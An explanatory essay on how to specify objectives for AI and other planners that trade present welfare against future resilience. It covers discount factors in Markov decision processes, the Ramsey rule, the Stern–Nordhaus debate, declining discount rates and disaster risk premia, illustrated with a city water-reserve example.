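# Specifying AI objectives that trade present welfare against uncertain future resilience

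## What an AI planner has to be told about present and future

A planner is a person, agency or AI system that chooses a course of action over time for other people. A water utility deciding how much storage to build is a planner, and so is a health ministry deciding how many beds to keep free for an epidemic. To choose, a planner needs an objective, which is a rule for ranking possible futures. Most objectives add up some measure of welfare, meaning how well people's lives go, and economists usually approximate welfare by a function of what people consume.

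Many planning decisions involve accepting somewhat less welfare now so that a system people depend on will break less easily later. A system is resilient to the extent that it can withstand a shock, recover from it or adapt to it, and keep doing what people need. Engineers and ecologists also use the word in narrower senses. A system that lacks resilience is fragile, meaning that a moderate shock causes a large or lasting loss. Resilience tends to look like waste in an ordinary year, because a spare pump or a half-empty hospital ward costs money whether or not a shock comes.

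The periods involved can be very long. *Choosing the Future*, by the economists Millner and Heal (2021), begins with the aqueduct at Segovia in Spain, which the emperor Domitian ordered towards the end of the first century. It brought water from mountains more than 15 km away and supplied the town almost continuously for over 1,800 years, so nearly everyone who drank from it was born after its builders had died.

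Software now makes some decisions of this kind. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that as the allocation of water, energy and transport is automated, control engineers have to make decisive assumptions about what society wants, and that these assumptions mostly follow industry norms and conventions. The economist Hauser (2025), in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence*, describes experiments in which an AI system sets the rules for sharing a common resource. In one, by Koster and colleagues, the system arrived at a rule that rewards people in proportion to their contributions while the resource is small and moves towards equal shares as it grows. Hauser warns that AI agents have no principles of fairness unless someone specifically instructs them. This is true of a program that maximises a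 stated objective. A language model does pick up moral attitudes from its training text, but nobody chose those attitudes to set how much the future should count.

### The problem in a form a program can use

The standard way to give a machine a problem of choice over time is a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains it with the example of a manager maintaining a bus engine. The engine is in one of two *states*, low mileage or high mileage. Each period the manager chooses between two *actions*, keeping the engine or replacing it. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state. An engine kept at low mileage moves to high mileage with probability 0.5, an engine kept at high mileage stays there, and a replacement always returns the engine to low mileage. Each action also brings a *reward*, a number that scores the period.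 Running a low-mileage engine earns 1, running a high-mileage engine earns 0.2, and a replacement costs 0.5. A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each state, such as "replace at high mileage". (This differs from a government's policy, and both senses come up often in this subject.) "Markov" means that each state must hold all the information about the past that helps to predict what comes next.

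The remaining part is the *discount factor*, written γ, a number usually between 0 and 1. The program multiplies a reward by γ once for each step of delay, and looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Rawat sets the discount factor γ at 0.9. The best policy is then to keep the engine when its mileage is low and replace it when its mileage is high, because at high mileage replacing is worth 4.31 and keeping 4.08. If γ is 0.5 and the engine, costs and probabilities stay the same, keeping is worth 0.40 at high mileage and replacing 0.23, so the best policy is never to replace the engine. Changing γ alone can therefore make a planner let its equipment run down instead of maintaining it.

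Economists more often speak of a *discount rate*, the yearly percentage by which the weight on a future cost or benefit falls. A rate of r corresponds to a factor of 1/(1 + r) for a step of one year, so a factor of 0.9 is a rate of about 11%, and 0.99 is about 1%. Raising the rate lowers the factor and so puts less weight on the future. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a Berkeley white paper for policymakers, uses "discount rate" for the factor itself, so readers moving between the two literatures have to check which one an author means.

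The two fields also discount for different reasons. Millner and Heal define the social discount rate as the rate at which the social value of a small change in consumption declines as the change moves further into the future. The most common formula for it, the Ramsey rule, combines impatience with the expected growth of consumption, so choosing a social rate involves a judgement about people. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves its policy by trial and error, the discount factor also has a mathematical purpose. Rawat explains that it keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and makes the calculation converge on a single answer, so designers often treat it as a setting to tune. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, says that the choice depends on the problem and that a value close to 1 is common.

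The effect of a discount factor close to 1 depends on how long each time step is. With a factor of 0.99, the weight on a reward halves in about 69 steps, which is 69 years if the program decides once a year and less than three days if it decides once an hour. An engineer who converts a yearly planning model to hourly decisions without changing the factor reduces the weight on the next generation to practically nothing.

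### The water reserve

Suppose the planner for a city's water supply can raise bills now to spend 100 million on a reserve. Without the reserve, a supply failure in year 50 would cost 1,000 million. The best estimate of the probability of that failure is 30%, and credible estimates range from 5% to 60%. Should the planner build the reserve?

The case is easy to write as a Markov decision process. The state records the year and whether the reserve exists, the actions are to build or not to build, the transition probability is the chance of failure, and the rewards are all negative, consisting of bills now and losses later. In real cases, a failure could come in any year, a reserve needs upkeep, and a planner can sometimes wait and learn more before committing the money. But even without these complications, the four figures do not determine an answer until someone makes four choices about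 the objective.

Human officials can leave these choices vague. A water board, for example, can promise to balance affordability against long-term security and decide what that means in each year's budget. The vagueness helps people support the promise even if they would never agree on how much weight each goal should get. The designer of an AI planner can't leave the weights open in this way, because anything left out of the objective still gets a value, usually zero or the software's default. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces unsettled questions of value in AI systems to vagueness in their specifications, and notes that these questions become more visible as the systems enter safety-critical infrastructure.

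### What counts as welfare now

The 100 million is measured in money, and how much welfare it represents depends on who pays. A rise in the water bill that a rich household hardly notices may force a poor one to go without heating. An objective that adds up only money counts the two losses as equal, and its designer may never have considered this.

Even a narrow technical decision can require a choice between defensible objectives. Hall and colleagues discuss households with solar panels on a local grid that cannot take all the power they generate, so the operator has to cut some of them back. The operator could minimize the total cut, which makes the most of renewable energy; minimize the largest single cut, which treats the grid as a public good open equally to all; or weigh each cut relative to what that household is allowed to produce, which never shuts anyone out completely. These rules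 give different households different amounts of power. Which rule is appropriate depends partly on what the operator can know. To add up losses across households, it must be able to say that one unit of loss to one household matters as much as one unit to another.

Gilbert and colleagues conclude that specifying a reward often amounts to making public policy. The water planner illustrates this. If its reward counts only bills and repair costs, it gives no weight to illness from bad water.

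### How later welfare counts

Besides the discount factor, a designer chooses how far ahead the program plans. Gilbert and colleagues stress that the agent does not set this horizon for itself. In their example, a self-driving car with too short a horizon may learn to brake hard just before every stop sign, and one with too long a horizon may crawl along to save fuel for congestion miles ahead. For a water planner, the horizon matters more than fine adjustments to the discount rate. Even with no discounting, a program that plans 40 years ahead gives full weight to every year up to the fortieth and no weight to a failure in year 50.

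It also matters whose later welfare is at stake. A resident aged 60 who pays the higher bill will almost certainly be dead by year 50, while a child of ten will be 60, and everyone under 50 in that year is unborn today. The reserve is partly a way for people now alive to protect their own later lives and partly a transfer to others, and a single discount rate does not distinguish between the two. The difference matters morally because people who give something up for their own old age can agree to the bargain and may live to judge it. People not yet born can neither vote on the reserve nor contribute to it, and, as Hauser points out, they cannot repay those who made the sacrifice. If the planner does not build the reserve, the unborn bear part of a loss that others decided to risk.

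Taking a discount rate from financial markets does not avoid the issue. The people most affected by a payoff in a hundred years are not yet born, and Millner and Heal argue that market rates reflect only the preferences of people now alive. They write that choosing social discount rates "amounts to choosing a substantial part of the future itself".

A designer also cannot settle how to weight time separately from how to weight people. In an example from Hall and colleagues, a controller assigns a task on two occasions, aiming to keep the burden on the worse-off person low. Each time, it can give the whole task to one of two people, who bears a burden of 10 while the other bears none, or split it, which puts a burden of 8 on each. The best choice depends on whether the controller compares the two people before or after adding up their burdens over time. If it compares them on each occasion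 separately, it splits the task both times, because 8 is less than 10. If it compares their totals over both occasions, it has them take turns, because each then bears 10 instead of 16.

### How risk and deep uncertainty count

*Risk*, in the strict sense, means that a planner does not know what will happen but has a single, well-supported set of probabilities, as an insurer has for house fires. *Deep uncertainty* means that people cannot agree on one set of probabilities, or that the evidence does not support one. The water reserve is much closer to deep uncertainty because, although the best estimate is 30%, the highest credible estimate is twelve times the lowest.

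An ordinary Markov decision process takes one number for each transition probability. If the designer enters 30%, the program ignores the range and treats the reserve as a bet at known odds. Other methods keep the range. A planner can judge each action by the least favourable probability in the range, or it can choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the result it gets and the best it could have had. These two rules can lead to different choices, and either choice can differ from the one based on 30% alone.

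Even when the probabilities are known, the designer must still decide how much a bad outcome should count. According to Hall and colleagues, control engineers usually use the expectation, which is the average of all outcomes weighted by their probability. They mention conditional value at risk as an alternative, which averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. A designer who uses the expectation without knowing about this alternative is still choosing how much bad outcomes count.

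### Whether resilience counts for itself

On one view, a reserve is worth only the losses it prevents. The objective then needs no separate term for it, because the 1,000 million loss already accounts for its value. On the other view, the capacity to cope has value of its own. People may care about living in a secure city, even in the many years when nothing fails, or the reserve may help in an emergency that the model omits. An objective that contains only the listed losses gives both benefits zero value.

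Adding a separate term for resilience counts the same protection twice if the objective already measures it through avoided losses. It may also lead a program that is rewarded for stored water to keep storing it through the drought people were saving it for.

### Six positions

There are six main positions on how to write the objective. *Discounted welfare* sums welfare over time at a discount rate and builds the reserve if that raises the total. *Resilience as insurance* keeps this sum but gives more weight to projects whose benefits come when society is doing badly. *Precaution* sets a limit on serious harm that present gains cannot justify exceeding, or plans for the worst case. *Resilience engineering* funds spare capacity and the ability to adapt, because the next shock may be one that nobody has listed. *Learning from people* infers the weights from what people choose or say they prefer.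 *Public decision* has legislatures, regulators or citizens set the weights openly and answer for them.

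## Discounted welfare: one rate built from impatience, inequality and growth

Discounted welfare is the usual approach in public economics. A planner estimates how each option would change people's consumption each year, converts those changes into welfare, and picks the option with the highest expected sum after discounting.

Without such a sum, a city has trouble comparing unlike projects. If it requires flood walls to earn 7% a year but reservoirs only 1%, it could move money from reservoirs to flood walls and leave later residents better off at no extra cost to present ones. A single discount rate prevents this inconsistency by converting the later benefits of any project into a *present value*, the amount today that is worth as much. The method also makes the disputed judgements explicit. Someone who thinks a plan neglects people not yet born can point to the number behind the problem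 and argue for a different one, which is hard to do with a promise to balance affordability and security.

There is also a consistency argument for a sum of this form. In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans worked out which principles lead to it, and Freeman and Groom (2026) explain his reasoning in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a study for the British Treasury. One principle is that each year's welfare counts separately, whatever happened the year before. Another, stationarity, is that if two plans give people the same consumption this year and differ only afterwards, the planner must rank them as it would if the later years began today. With some technical conditions, these principles allow only a sum in which the weight on welfare shrinks by the same factor every year. A planner with that objective will still want to carry out its plan when the later steps arrive, unless it has learned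 something new. But because it counts each year separately, it cannot object to a long decline as such, only to low welfare in the years concerned.

### Deriving the Ramsey rule

The discount rate for money follows from the welfare sum in a few steps. The formula goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published it in 1928. Write c₀ for average consumption today, cₜ for average consumption in year t, and U(c) for the welfare that people get from consuming c. The planner maximises

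W = U(c₀) + U(c₁)/(1 + δ) + U(c₂)/(1 + δ)² + …

where δ is the rate at which later welfare loses weight.

Now take a small project that costs one unit of consumption today and returns x units in year t. The cost lowers W by U′(c₀), the welfare people get from their last unit of consumption today, which economists call marginal utility. The return raises W by x × U′(cₜ)/(1 + δ)ᵗ. Setting the loss equal to the gain shows what one unit in year t is worth today:

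Dₜ = U′(cₜ)/U′(c₀) × 1/(1 + δ)ᵗ

An extra unit means less to people who already have a lot. Economists usually assume that marginal utility falls by η% whenever consumption rises by 1%, so that U′(c) = c^(−η). If consumption grows at a steady rate g, people in year t consume (1 + g)ᵗ times as much as people today, and

Dₜ = 1/[(1 + δ)(1 + g)^η]ᵗ

Discounting money at a yearly rate r means that Dₜ = 1/(1 + r)ᵗ. So 1 + r equals (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η, and for small percentages this is very nearly

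r = δ + ηg

This is the Ramsey rule. Its first parameter, δ, is *pure time preference*, which gives later welfare less weight only because it is later. The second, η, is the *elasticity of marginal utility*. At η = 1, an extra unit adds half as much welfare for someone who consumes twice as much, and at η = 2 it adds a quarter as much. Choosing η is therefore a judgement about inequality, since a planner with a high η is reluctant to take from a poorer generation to benefit a richer one. The third, g, is a forecast of growth. If people in year 50 will be poorer than people today, g is negative, and the discount rate can fall below zero.

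Researchers have tried to estimate η from behaviour, and Freeman and Groom collect the British results. If income tax is meant to impose the same sacrifice of welfare on everyone, the tax schedule implies an η of about 1.5. Surveys of life satisfaction imply about 1.3, the response of national consumption to interest rates about 1.6, and household spending on insurance about 2.2. Freeman and Groom give less weight to the last two figures because they show how people treat their own money, while a planner needs to know how society should treat different generations.

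The derivation contains two discount rates, and the one a planner should use depends on its reward. If the reward is money, the yearly discount factor should be 1/(1 + r). If the reward is welfare, calculated with a function like U, the factor should be 1/(1 + δ), because that function already accounts for growth. A designer who combines a welfare reward with r discounts for growth twice.

### Stern against Nordhaus

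The best-known dispute over these numbers concerns climate change. In 2006 a review for the British government, led by the economist Nicholas Stern, called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, who created the DICE model of the climate and the economy, replied that the conclusion depended on the discount rate.

CORE Econ's *Discounting, external effects, and the future of the planet*, a unit of an economics textbook, compares the discount rates used by the economists Stern and Nordhaus. Both discount by 1.3% a year because later generations will probably be richer. Stern adds 0.1% for the chance that humanity dies out, for a total of 1.4%. Nordhaus adds 3% for impatience, which he estimates from market interest rates, for a total of 4.3%. A benefit of $100 in a hundred years is therefore worth $24.90 today at Stern's rate and $1.48 at Nordhaus's. Stern recommended a carbon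 price of $360 a ton for 2015, and Nordhaus recommended $35. Discounting explains only part of that gap, because Nordhaus also thought Stern's estimates of climate damage were too high.

The two rates lead to opposite decisions about the water reserve. A 30% chance of losing 1,000 million in year 50 is an expected loss of 300 million. If the reserve would prevent all of it, that protection is worth about 150 million today at Stern's rate of 1.4% and about 37 million at Nordhaus's rate of 4.3%. The reserve costs 100 million, so a planner would build it at Stern's rate but not at Nordhaus's. Building it is worthwhile at any rate below about 2.2%.

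Pure time preference makes nearly all the difference. Growth of 1.3% with η at 1 reduces the 300 million to about 157 million. Adding Stern's 0.1% lowers that by about 7 million, while adding Nordhaus's 3% instead lowers it by about 120 million. The choice of rate also determines whether the dispute about probability matters. At 1.4%, the reserve is worth building if the chance of failure is above 20%, which is well inside the credible range of 5% to 60%, so better evidence could change the decision. At 4.3%, the chance would have to exceed 82%, which is higher than any credible estimate, so a planner using that rate could ignore the engineers' disagreement.

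Stern derives the rate from ethics. The unborn count as much as the living, so impatience has no place in it, and only growth and the risk of extinction remain. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, starts from what people can observe. Investors earn a certain return on capital, consumption grows at a certain rate, and a planner whose model is to fit both facts cannot choose δ and η independently. With a return of 4.3% and growth of 1.3%, for example, an η of 1 requires a δ of 3%, an η of 2 requires 1.7%, and an η of 3 requires 0.4%. The market fixes the total and leaves the split open. This weakens a common complaint against Nordhaus, that a 3% discount on the welfare of the unborn is indefensible, because someone could accept the 4.3% and explain most of it by concern for the poorer generation, which is the present one. (Nordhaus calls δ "the social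 discount rate", a name that most economists use for r.)

The best argument for a market rate is that the money has other uses. If the city can invest 100 million at 4.3%, it will have about 820 million in year 50, far more than the expected loss of 300 million, so building the reserve would do less for the same people. Nordhaus similarly argues that a society should put its money first into the investments with the highest returns and tighten its climate policy as it grows richer.

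But the comparison only works if someone sets up the fund, no later council spends it, and money can buy water in the year of the failure. A city that rejects the reserve usually spends the 100 million on something else or never raises it. The market rate is then the return on a fund that the people of year 50 won't have.

There are also doubts about what market rates measure. Millner and Heal argue that market prices leave out the unborn and reflect people's mistaken beliefs about the future. Where markets fail, as they do with pollution, today's prices also differ from those that would hold once governments had corrected the failure. Freeman and Groom point out that people save for their own descendants and many also care about other people's, but nobody saving privately accounts for the benefit to strangers who care about the saver's children. In one numerical illustration they report,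 if concern for other families' descendants is only 10 to 20% higher than saving reveals, the right discount rate falls by 20 to 40%. They recommend using market rates as a check on an ethical choice, which seems right for the reserve. A planner who discounts at 1.4% while capital earns 4.3% should be able to explain why the city does not simply invest.

### Should later welfare count for less?

Ramsey set δ to zero. He wrote that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". A child who falls ill from bad water in year 50 suffers as much as a child who falls ill this year. At a δ of 3%, a planner treats one such illness now as equal to more than four in year 50 or 19 in year 100. The discount rate can still be above zero when δ is zero, because the growth term remains.

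The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit defended the same view in 1992. They accepted that later benefits are often less certain, but held that a planner should then discount for the probability rather than for the time. For example, the chance that a reserve proves useful may rise for decades as the pipes age, but a constant yearly discount would imply that it falls every year.

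One reply is that a δ near zero would require people now alive to sacrifice too much. Nordhaus imagines that scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. On Stern's assumptions, the world should be willing to give up 15% of a year's consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove it. Each year's loss is trivial, but the weights fall so slowly that centuries of losses add up. A δ near zero can also imply very high saving. In the simplest growth model, where all income comes from capital that earns a fixed return r, the best share of income to save under the Ramsey rule is (r − δ)/(ηr). With a return of 4%, a δ of 0.1% and an η of 1, people should save 97.5% of their income for descendants who will be far richer than they are.

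These results depend on η as much as on δ. If η is 2, the best saving rate in the same model drops to about 49%, and the justified payment for removing the wrinkle drops below 0.1% of a year's consumption. A planner can therefore protect the present generation by caring more about inequality, without holding that later welfare matters less. But a higher η also weakens the case for the reserve. With Stern's δ, growth of 1.3% and an η of 2, the discount rate is 2.7%, the protection is worth about 79 million, and the planner does not build. The decision switches from building to not building when η reaches about 1.6, and the British estimates lie on both sides of that value. Someone who is sure that the unborn count equally can still reject the reserve because the unborn will be richer.

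Koopmans's principles raise a separate problem for a zero δ, because a planner can satisfy all of them over an endless future only if δ is above zero. Mintz-Woo (2019) explains in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* that the philosopher John Broome takes this as a reason to give up one of the technical conditions. For a planner with a fixed horizon, the sum is finite and the problem does not arise.

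The risk of extinction is the reason even Stern accepts for setting δ above zero. A planner should multiply the welfare of each future year by the chance that humanity still exists then. If the yearly risk of extinction is constant, this has the same effect as adding that risk to δ. Freeman and Groom calculate that Stern's 0.1% a year implies about a 9.5% chance that humanity dies out within a century, while 0.7% implies 50% and 1% implies 63%.

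Earlier British guidance drew support for a figure of 1% from the share of the population that dies each year, which is different from the risk of extinction. Freeman and Groom show why the difference matters by comparing two imaginary societies with the same population and level of welfare. Everybody dies at 65 in one and at 70 in the other, and a newborn replaces each person who dies. A planner who discounted for individual deaths would give the future less weight in the first society, although just as many people enjoy just as much welfare there each year. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches the same result for families. If births replace deaths, a family that cares equally about all its members should discount only for extinction.

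The paradox in their title is that people who come to believe in a higher risk of extinction discount the future more, and so become less willing to pay to reduce that risk. Similarly, if a planner's designer adds the danger of collapse to δ, the planner will spend less on preventing collapse as the danger grows. Adding a risk to δ is sound only if the planner's choices cannot affect that risk. Freeman and Groom recommend modelling any other risk directly, as an event with its own probability and losses. Most catastrophes also leave survivors, and because the survivors are poorer, an extra unit of consumption is worth more to them, which is a reason for a lower discount rate.

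Mintz-Woo extends the argument from extinction to other events that a model leaves out. A planner may discount for such an event if its probability does not depend on anything in the model and if, once it has happened, the planner's earlier choice makes no difference to the value of what follows. When the planner compares the expected value of the options, outcomes that are equally likely and equally good under every option cancel. This leaves only the cases in which the choice matters, weighted by their total probability. If that probability shrinks by a steady percentage each year, a discount rate describes it exactly.

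For the reserve, such events include everybody leaving the city, or a cheap new source of fresh water making storage pointless. If they have a combined chance of 0.5% a year, the reserve loses about 22% of its value over 50 years. An earthquake that breaks the mains does not qualify, even if the designer forgot it, because the harm it does depends on whether the city has a reserve. Mintz-Woo's example of an event that fails the second condition is a plague whose toll depends on population, which earlier policy affects. The second condition is important for resilience because spare capacity would help in many of the surprises that a designer leaves out. A general allowance for "unknown events" in δ would lower the reserve's value on account of surprises that should raise it.

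None of these replies justifies counting welfare for less because of its date alone. Extinction and omitted events are matters of probability, as Cowen and Parfit said. The remaining defence of a positive δ is that people may give some priority to their own generation, much as parents do to their own children. The economist Kenneth Arrow took this view, quoting Rabbi Hillel: "If I am not for myself, then who is for me?" Freeman and Groom settle on 0.5%, partly because it is the median answer among economists. At a δ of zero, and with no growth or risk, a planner would not care whether a city gets its hospital now or in 140 years. At 0.5%, one hospital now is worth two in 140 years, and they think two is still too few. They conclude that δ is a crude tool for this purpose and that fairness between generations needs a separate check.

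### When the rate is uncertain

Economic growth and interest rates over the next century are uncertain. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, doubted Stern's very low discount rate but stressed how unsure economists are about which rate to use. A planner who is unsure of the rate should discount distant benefits at less than the average of the possible rates, and the effective rate falls as the horizon lengthens. Weitzman had described this effect in 1998 for interest rates, and Christian Gollier developed it for economic growth.

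This is because the planner has to average the weights rather than the rates. Suppose the right rate is constant and equally likely to be 1% or 7%.

| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.508 | 0.707 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 0.608 | 0.034 | 0.321 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.001 | 0.185 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 0.137 | 0.000001 | 0.068 | 1.4% |

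At a rate of 7%, a benefit a hundred years away has almost no present value, so nearly all of its expected value comes from the case in which the rate is 1%. The average weight of 0.185 is equivalent to a constant rate of about 1.7%. A planner who used the average rate of 4% would get a weight of 0.02, about nine times too small. In the long run, the effective rate approaches the lowest rate the planner considers possible. The effect is already large at 50 years. The reserve's protection is worth about 96 million, just short of its cost, but would be worth only 42 million at a flat 4%.

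Weitzman also applied this method to disagreement among experts, treating each expert's rate as one of the possibilities. A planner who gave Stern's and Nordhaus's rates equal weight would value the protection at about 93 million. This corresponds to a rate of 2.4%, which is lower than the simple average of their rates, 2.85%.

How quickly the rate should fall depends on how long periods of high or low growth last. In the table, the rate is unknown but permanent. If growth instead varied at random from year to year, good and bad years would largely offset each other over a century, and uncertainty would lower the rate by roughly the same small amount at every horizon. Freeman and Groom find little sign of persistence in a first look at British consumption data since 1948. The correlation between one year's growth and the next is 0.12, too small to distinguish from chance. On that evidence,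 the declining schedule that the Treasury has used since 2003 may be too steep. But 76 years of data are too short a record to show much about the century-long changes in growth that matter for an infrastructure project.

A planner whose discount rate falls because growth is uncertain can keep to its plans, revising them only as it learns how growth turns out. A planner that lowers δ itself, to treat later generations impartially, may make plans that those generations would reverse. Freeman and Groom give an example in which δ is 0.5% for the first 30 years and zero afterwards, with a growth term of 2% throughout. The government compares two projects of equal cost, one that returns £100 after 40 years and one that returns £125 after 50. Today it prefers the longer project, which has a present value of £39.58 against £38.67 for the shorter one. Thirty years later, the officials in charge restart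 the same schedule from their own date and prefer the shorter project.

### What economists and philosophers recommend

Most experts favour a discount rate between Stern's and Nordhaus's, though some go lower or higher. In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 200 economists who had published on discounting. They asked for a long-term rate for benefits that are certain, so respondents did not have to allow for the risks of a particular project. The median recommendation was 2% and the mean 2.3%, with answers from 0 to 10%. More than three-quarters of the economists found 2% acceptable, and 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. An earlier survey by Weitzman, with over 2,000 economists, produced answers from −3% to 27%.

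The most common answer for the rate of pure time preference was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. The simple Ramsey rule helps organise the debate, but most of the economists did not rely on it alone to choose a discount rate. When Drupp and colleagues put each economist's own values for δ, η and g into the rule, the result for most of them differed from the rate they had recommended. Many wanted to allow for uncertainty, for the growing scarcity of things like clean water that markets do not price, or for ideas of fairness that a sum of welfare leaves out.

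In a close case like the water reserve, even a small difference between rates the economists accept can change the decision. The planner builds the reserve at the median rate of 2%, when the protection is worth about 111 million, but not at the mean of 2.3%, when it is worth about 96 million. Across the range that nearly all the economists are comfortable with, the value falls from 182 million at 1% to 68 million at 3%.

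Philosophers gave similar numbers, with strong support for a 2% rate reported in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and Freeman, 2023). According to *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*, a summary from the lead author's university, the University of Copenhagen, the team could find only 46 philosophers in the world with expertise in discounting. Of the 29 who replied, 91% were reported as comfortable with 2%, compared with 77% of the economists. But almost half of the 29 did not recommend a rate, so the 91% probably describes about fifteen people. The philosophers' median rate of pure time preference was zero. Many of them disliked reducing the question to economic parameters, and those who would not name a number may have objected most strongly. Agreement on 2% is useful to a planner that needs a figure, but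 it is weak evidence that the figure is right, because people reached it from contradictory premises.

Modellers now use the surveys as inputs. When the philosophers' survey team entered its respondents' views into an updated version of DICE, the best policy kept warming within the United Nations targets. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds an AI industry to DICE and takes its baseline discount rate from the economists' mean answer. It also tests the philosophers' mean, Stern's value and the one Nordhaus used in 2016. The discount rate and the assumed relation between warming and economic damage are the two main influences on the best carbon price. Uncertainty about AI's own emissions matters much less. Using the mean rather than the median can raise the baseline rate, because a few high answers pull up a mean but not a median.

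Ye and colleagues also show how widely growth forecasts can differ. Income per person grows by 1.8% a year at the end of the century without AI, by 2.1% if AI resembles earlier information technology, and by 4.1% if it resembles an industrial revolution. In the Ramsey rule, the growth forecast directly changes the discount rate. With a δ of 0.5% and an η of 1, steady growth of 1.8% gives a discount rate of 2.3%, and the reserve's protection is worth about 96 million. Steady growth of 4.1% gives a rate of 4.6% and lowers that value to about 32 million, because the planner then expects the people whose water fails in year 50 to be more than seven times as rich as the people who would pay for the reserve.

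## Valuing resilience as insurance within the welfare sum

The value of 32 million reflects only the average wealth people are likely to have. But wars, epidemics and long droughts can cut off a city's water and make its people poor at the same time. A planner who multiplies the average loss by a weight based on average growth misses this connection.

People who see resilience as insurance think the welfare sum can account for its value without a separate goal. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less, so a family will pay more for fire insurance than it expects to get back. For the same reason, a city should pay more for a reserve than the loss it expects to avoid, provided the reserve is most useful when people are poor.

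### Deriving the risk premium

In the derivation of the Ramsey rule, one unit of consumption in year t has a weight of U′(cₜ)/U′(c₀) × 1/(1 + δ)ᵗ today. Call this weight mₜ. Nobody knows cₜ in advance, so mₜ is uncertain too. It is high if society turns out poor and low if society turns out rich. A project that pays an uncertain benefit bₜ is worth the average of mₜ × bₜ over all the possible outcomes. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the *covariance*, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

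E[mₜbₜ] = E[mₜ] × E[bₜ] + Cov(mₜ, bₜ)

Dividing by the expected benefit and converting the result into a yearly rate gives

rate = −(1/t) ln E[mₜ] − (1/t) ln(1 + Cov(mₜ, bₜ)/(E[mₜ] × E[bₜ]))

The first term is the *risk-free rate*, the right rate for a benefit that is certain. The second is the *risk premium*. A project that pays off mostly when society is rich has a negative covariance with mₜ, so its premium is positive and the planner discounts it more heavily. The premium is negative if the project pays off mostly when society is poor, and the planner then discounts it at less than the risk-free rate.

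Suppose consumption in year 50 has a 10% chance of being half its normal level. If η is 1.25, a unit of consumption in that slump is worth about 2.4 times (2^1.25) as much as in normal times. The reserve still prevents an expected loss of 300 million, but the value of that protection depends on what causes the failures.

| Cause of failure | Chance in a slump | Chance in normal times | Value relative to a certain 300 million | Yearly premium |
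|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents unrelated to the economy | 30% | 30% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Crises that also make society poor | 100% | 22% | 1.28 | −0.5% |
| Demand outgrowing supply in good times | 0% | 33% | 0.88 | +0.3% |

The protection is worth as much as a certain payment of about 385 million if crises cause the failures, but less than its average benefit suggests if the city runs short only when it is booming. So a reserve doesn't count as insurance for society just because it guards against something bad.

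A project has *systematic risk* to the extent that its benefits rise and fall with society's wealth. Many serious risks, such as a contractor going bankrupt or committing fraud, are not systematic. A planner should include these in the project's expected costs and not adjust the discount rate for them. In 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that a government can ignore risk altogether, because it spreads each project's gains and losses over many taxpayers. This works only if the project's returns are unrelated to taxpayers' other income, because spreading a loss does not help much if everyone is already poorer when it occurs.

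The value of resilience as insurance comes almost entirely from rare disasters, because the ordinary ups and downs of an economy have little effect on the premium. Freeman and Groom consider a project expected to bring £100 million in ten years, give or take £50 million. With an η of 1 and British consumption as steady as it has been since 1948, the project's premium could not exceed 0.22%, even if its benefits followed consumption perfectly. They then add a 2% chance that consumption collapses during the ten years. The premium becomes 0.75% if the project would lose £200 million in the collapse, and −0.61% if it would bring £500 million.

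### The British review of 2026

In December 2025 the Treasury appointed Freeman and Groom to review the discount rate in the Green Book, the British government's guide to appraising public projects. They reported in June 2026, and the Treasury was free to accept or reject their advice.

Freeman and Groom keep pure time preference at 0.5%, raise η from 1 to 1.25 and lower expected growth from 2% to 1.5% a year. The Ramsey rule then gives a discount rate of 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5%, or 2.375%. They subtract 0.5 percentage points for rare disasters, which leaves 1.875%. The possibility of a much poorer future makes even a guaranteed future benefit more valuable, because a unit of consumption gains more value in a disaster than it loses in an equally large boom.

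The size of that adjustment is a judgement based on few events. Between 1831 and 2025, British consumption per person fell by more than 5% in only five years: 1916, 1917, 1921, 1940 and 2020. A model fitted to those years gives an adjustment of about −0.7%. A harsher model, which assumes a 1.7% chance each year that consumption falls by 29%, gives −1.6%. But roughly half of each figure comes from the lower average growth that disasters cause, which a forecast based on past growth may already include. So −0.5% looks reasonable, if slightly cautious.

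Freeman and Groom then round 1.875% up to a risk-free rate of 2%. They regard the Ramsey rule as a simplification and check its result against other evidence. Inflation-linked British government bonds yield slightly over 2%, and Freeman and Groom's survey and much foreign guidance also support a rate of 2%.

For an average public project they add a premium of 1%, since most projects bring more benefit when the economy is doing well. Their welfare model gives only 0.5%, survey answers are close to 1%, and financial market data imply 1.9%. The 1% premium brings the standard rate to 3%.

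*Social insurance projects*, such as preparing for pandemics or preventing the largest terrorist attacks, get a premium of −0.5% and so a rate of 1.5%. These public projects protect society against severe, widespread shocks, and their benefits are greatest in a deep economic decline. The premium is again a compromise between two models: for a project whose benefits are 80% higher than usual in a disaster, the model based on British history gives about −0.3% and the harsher model −0.7%.

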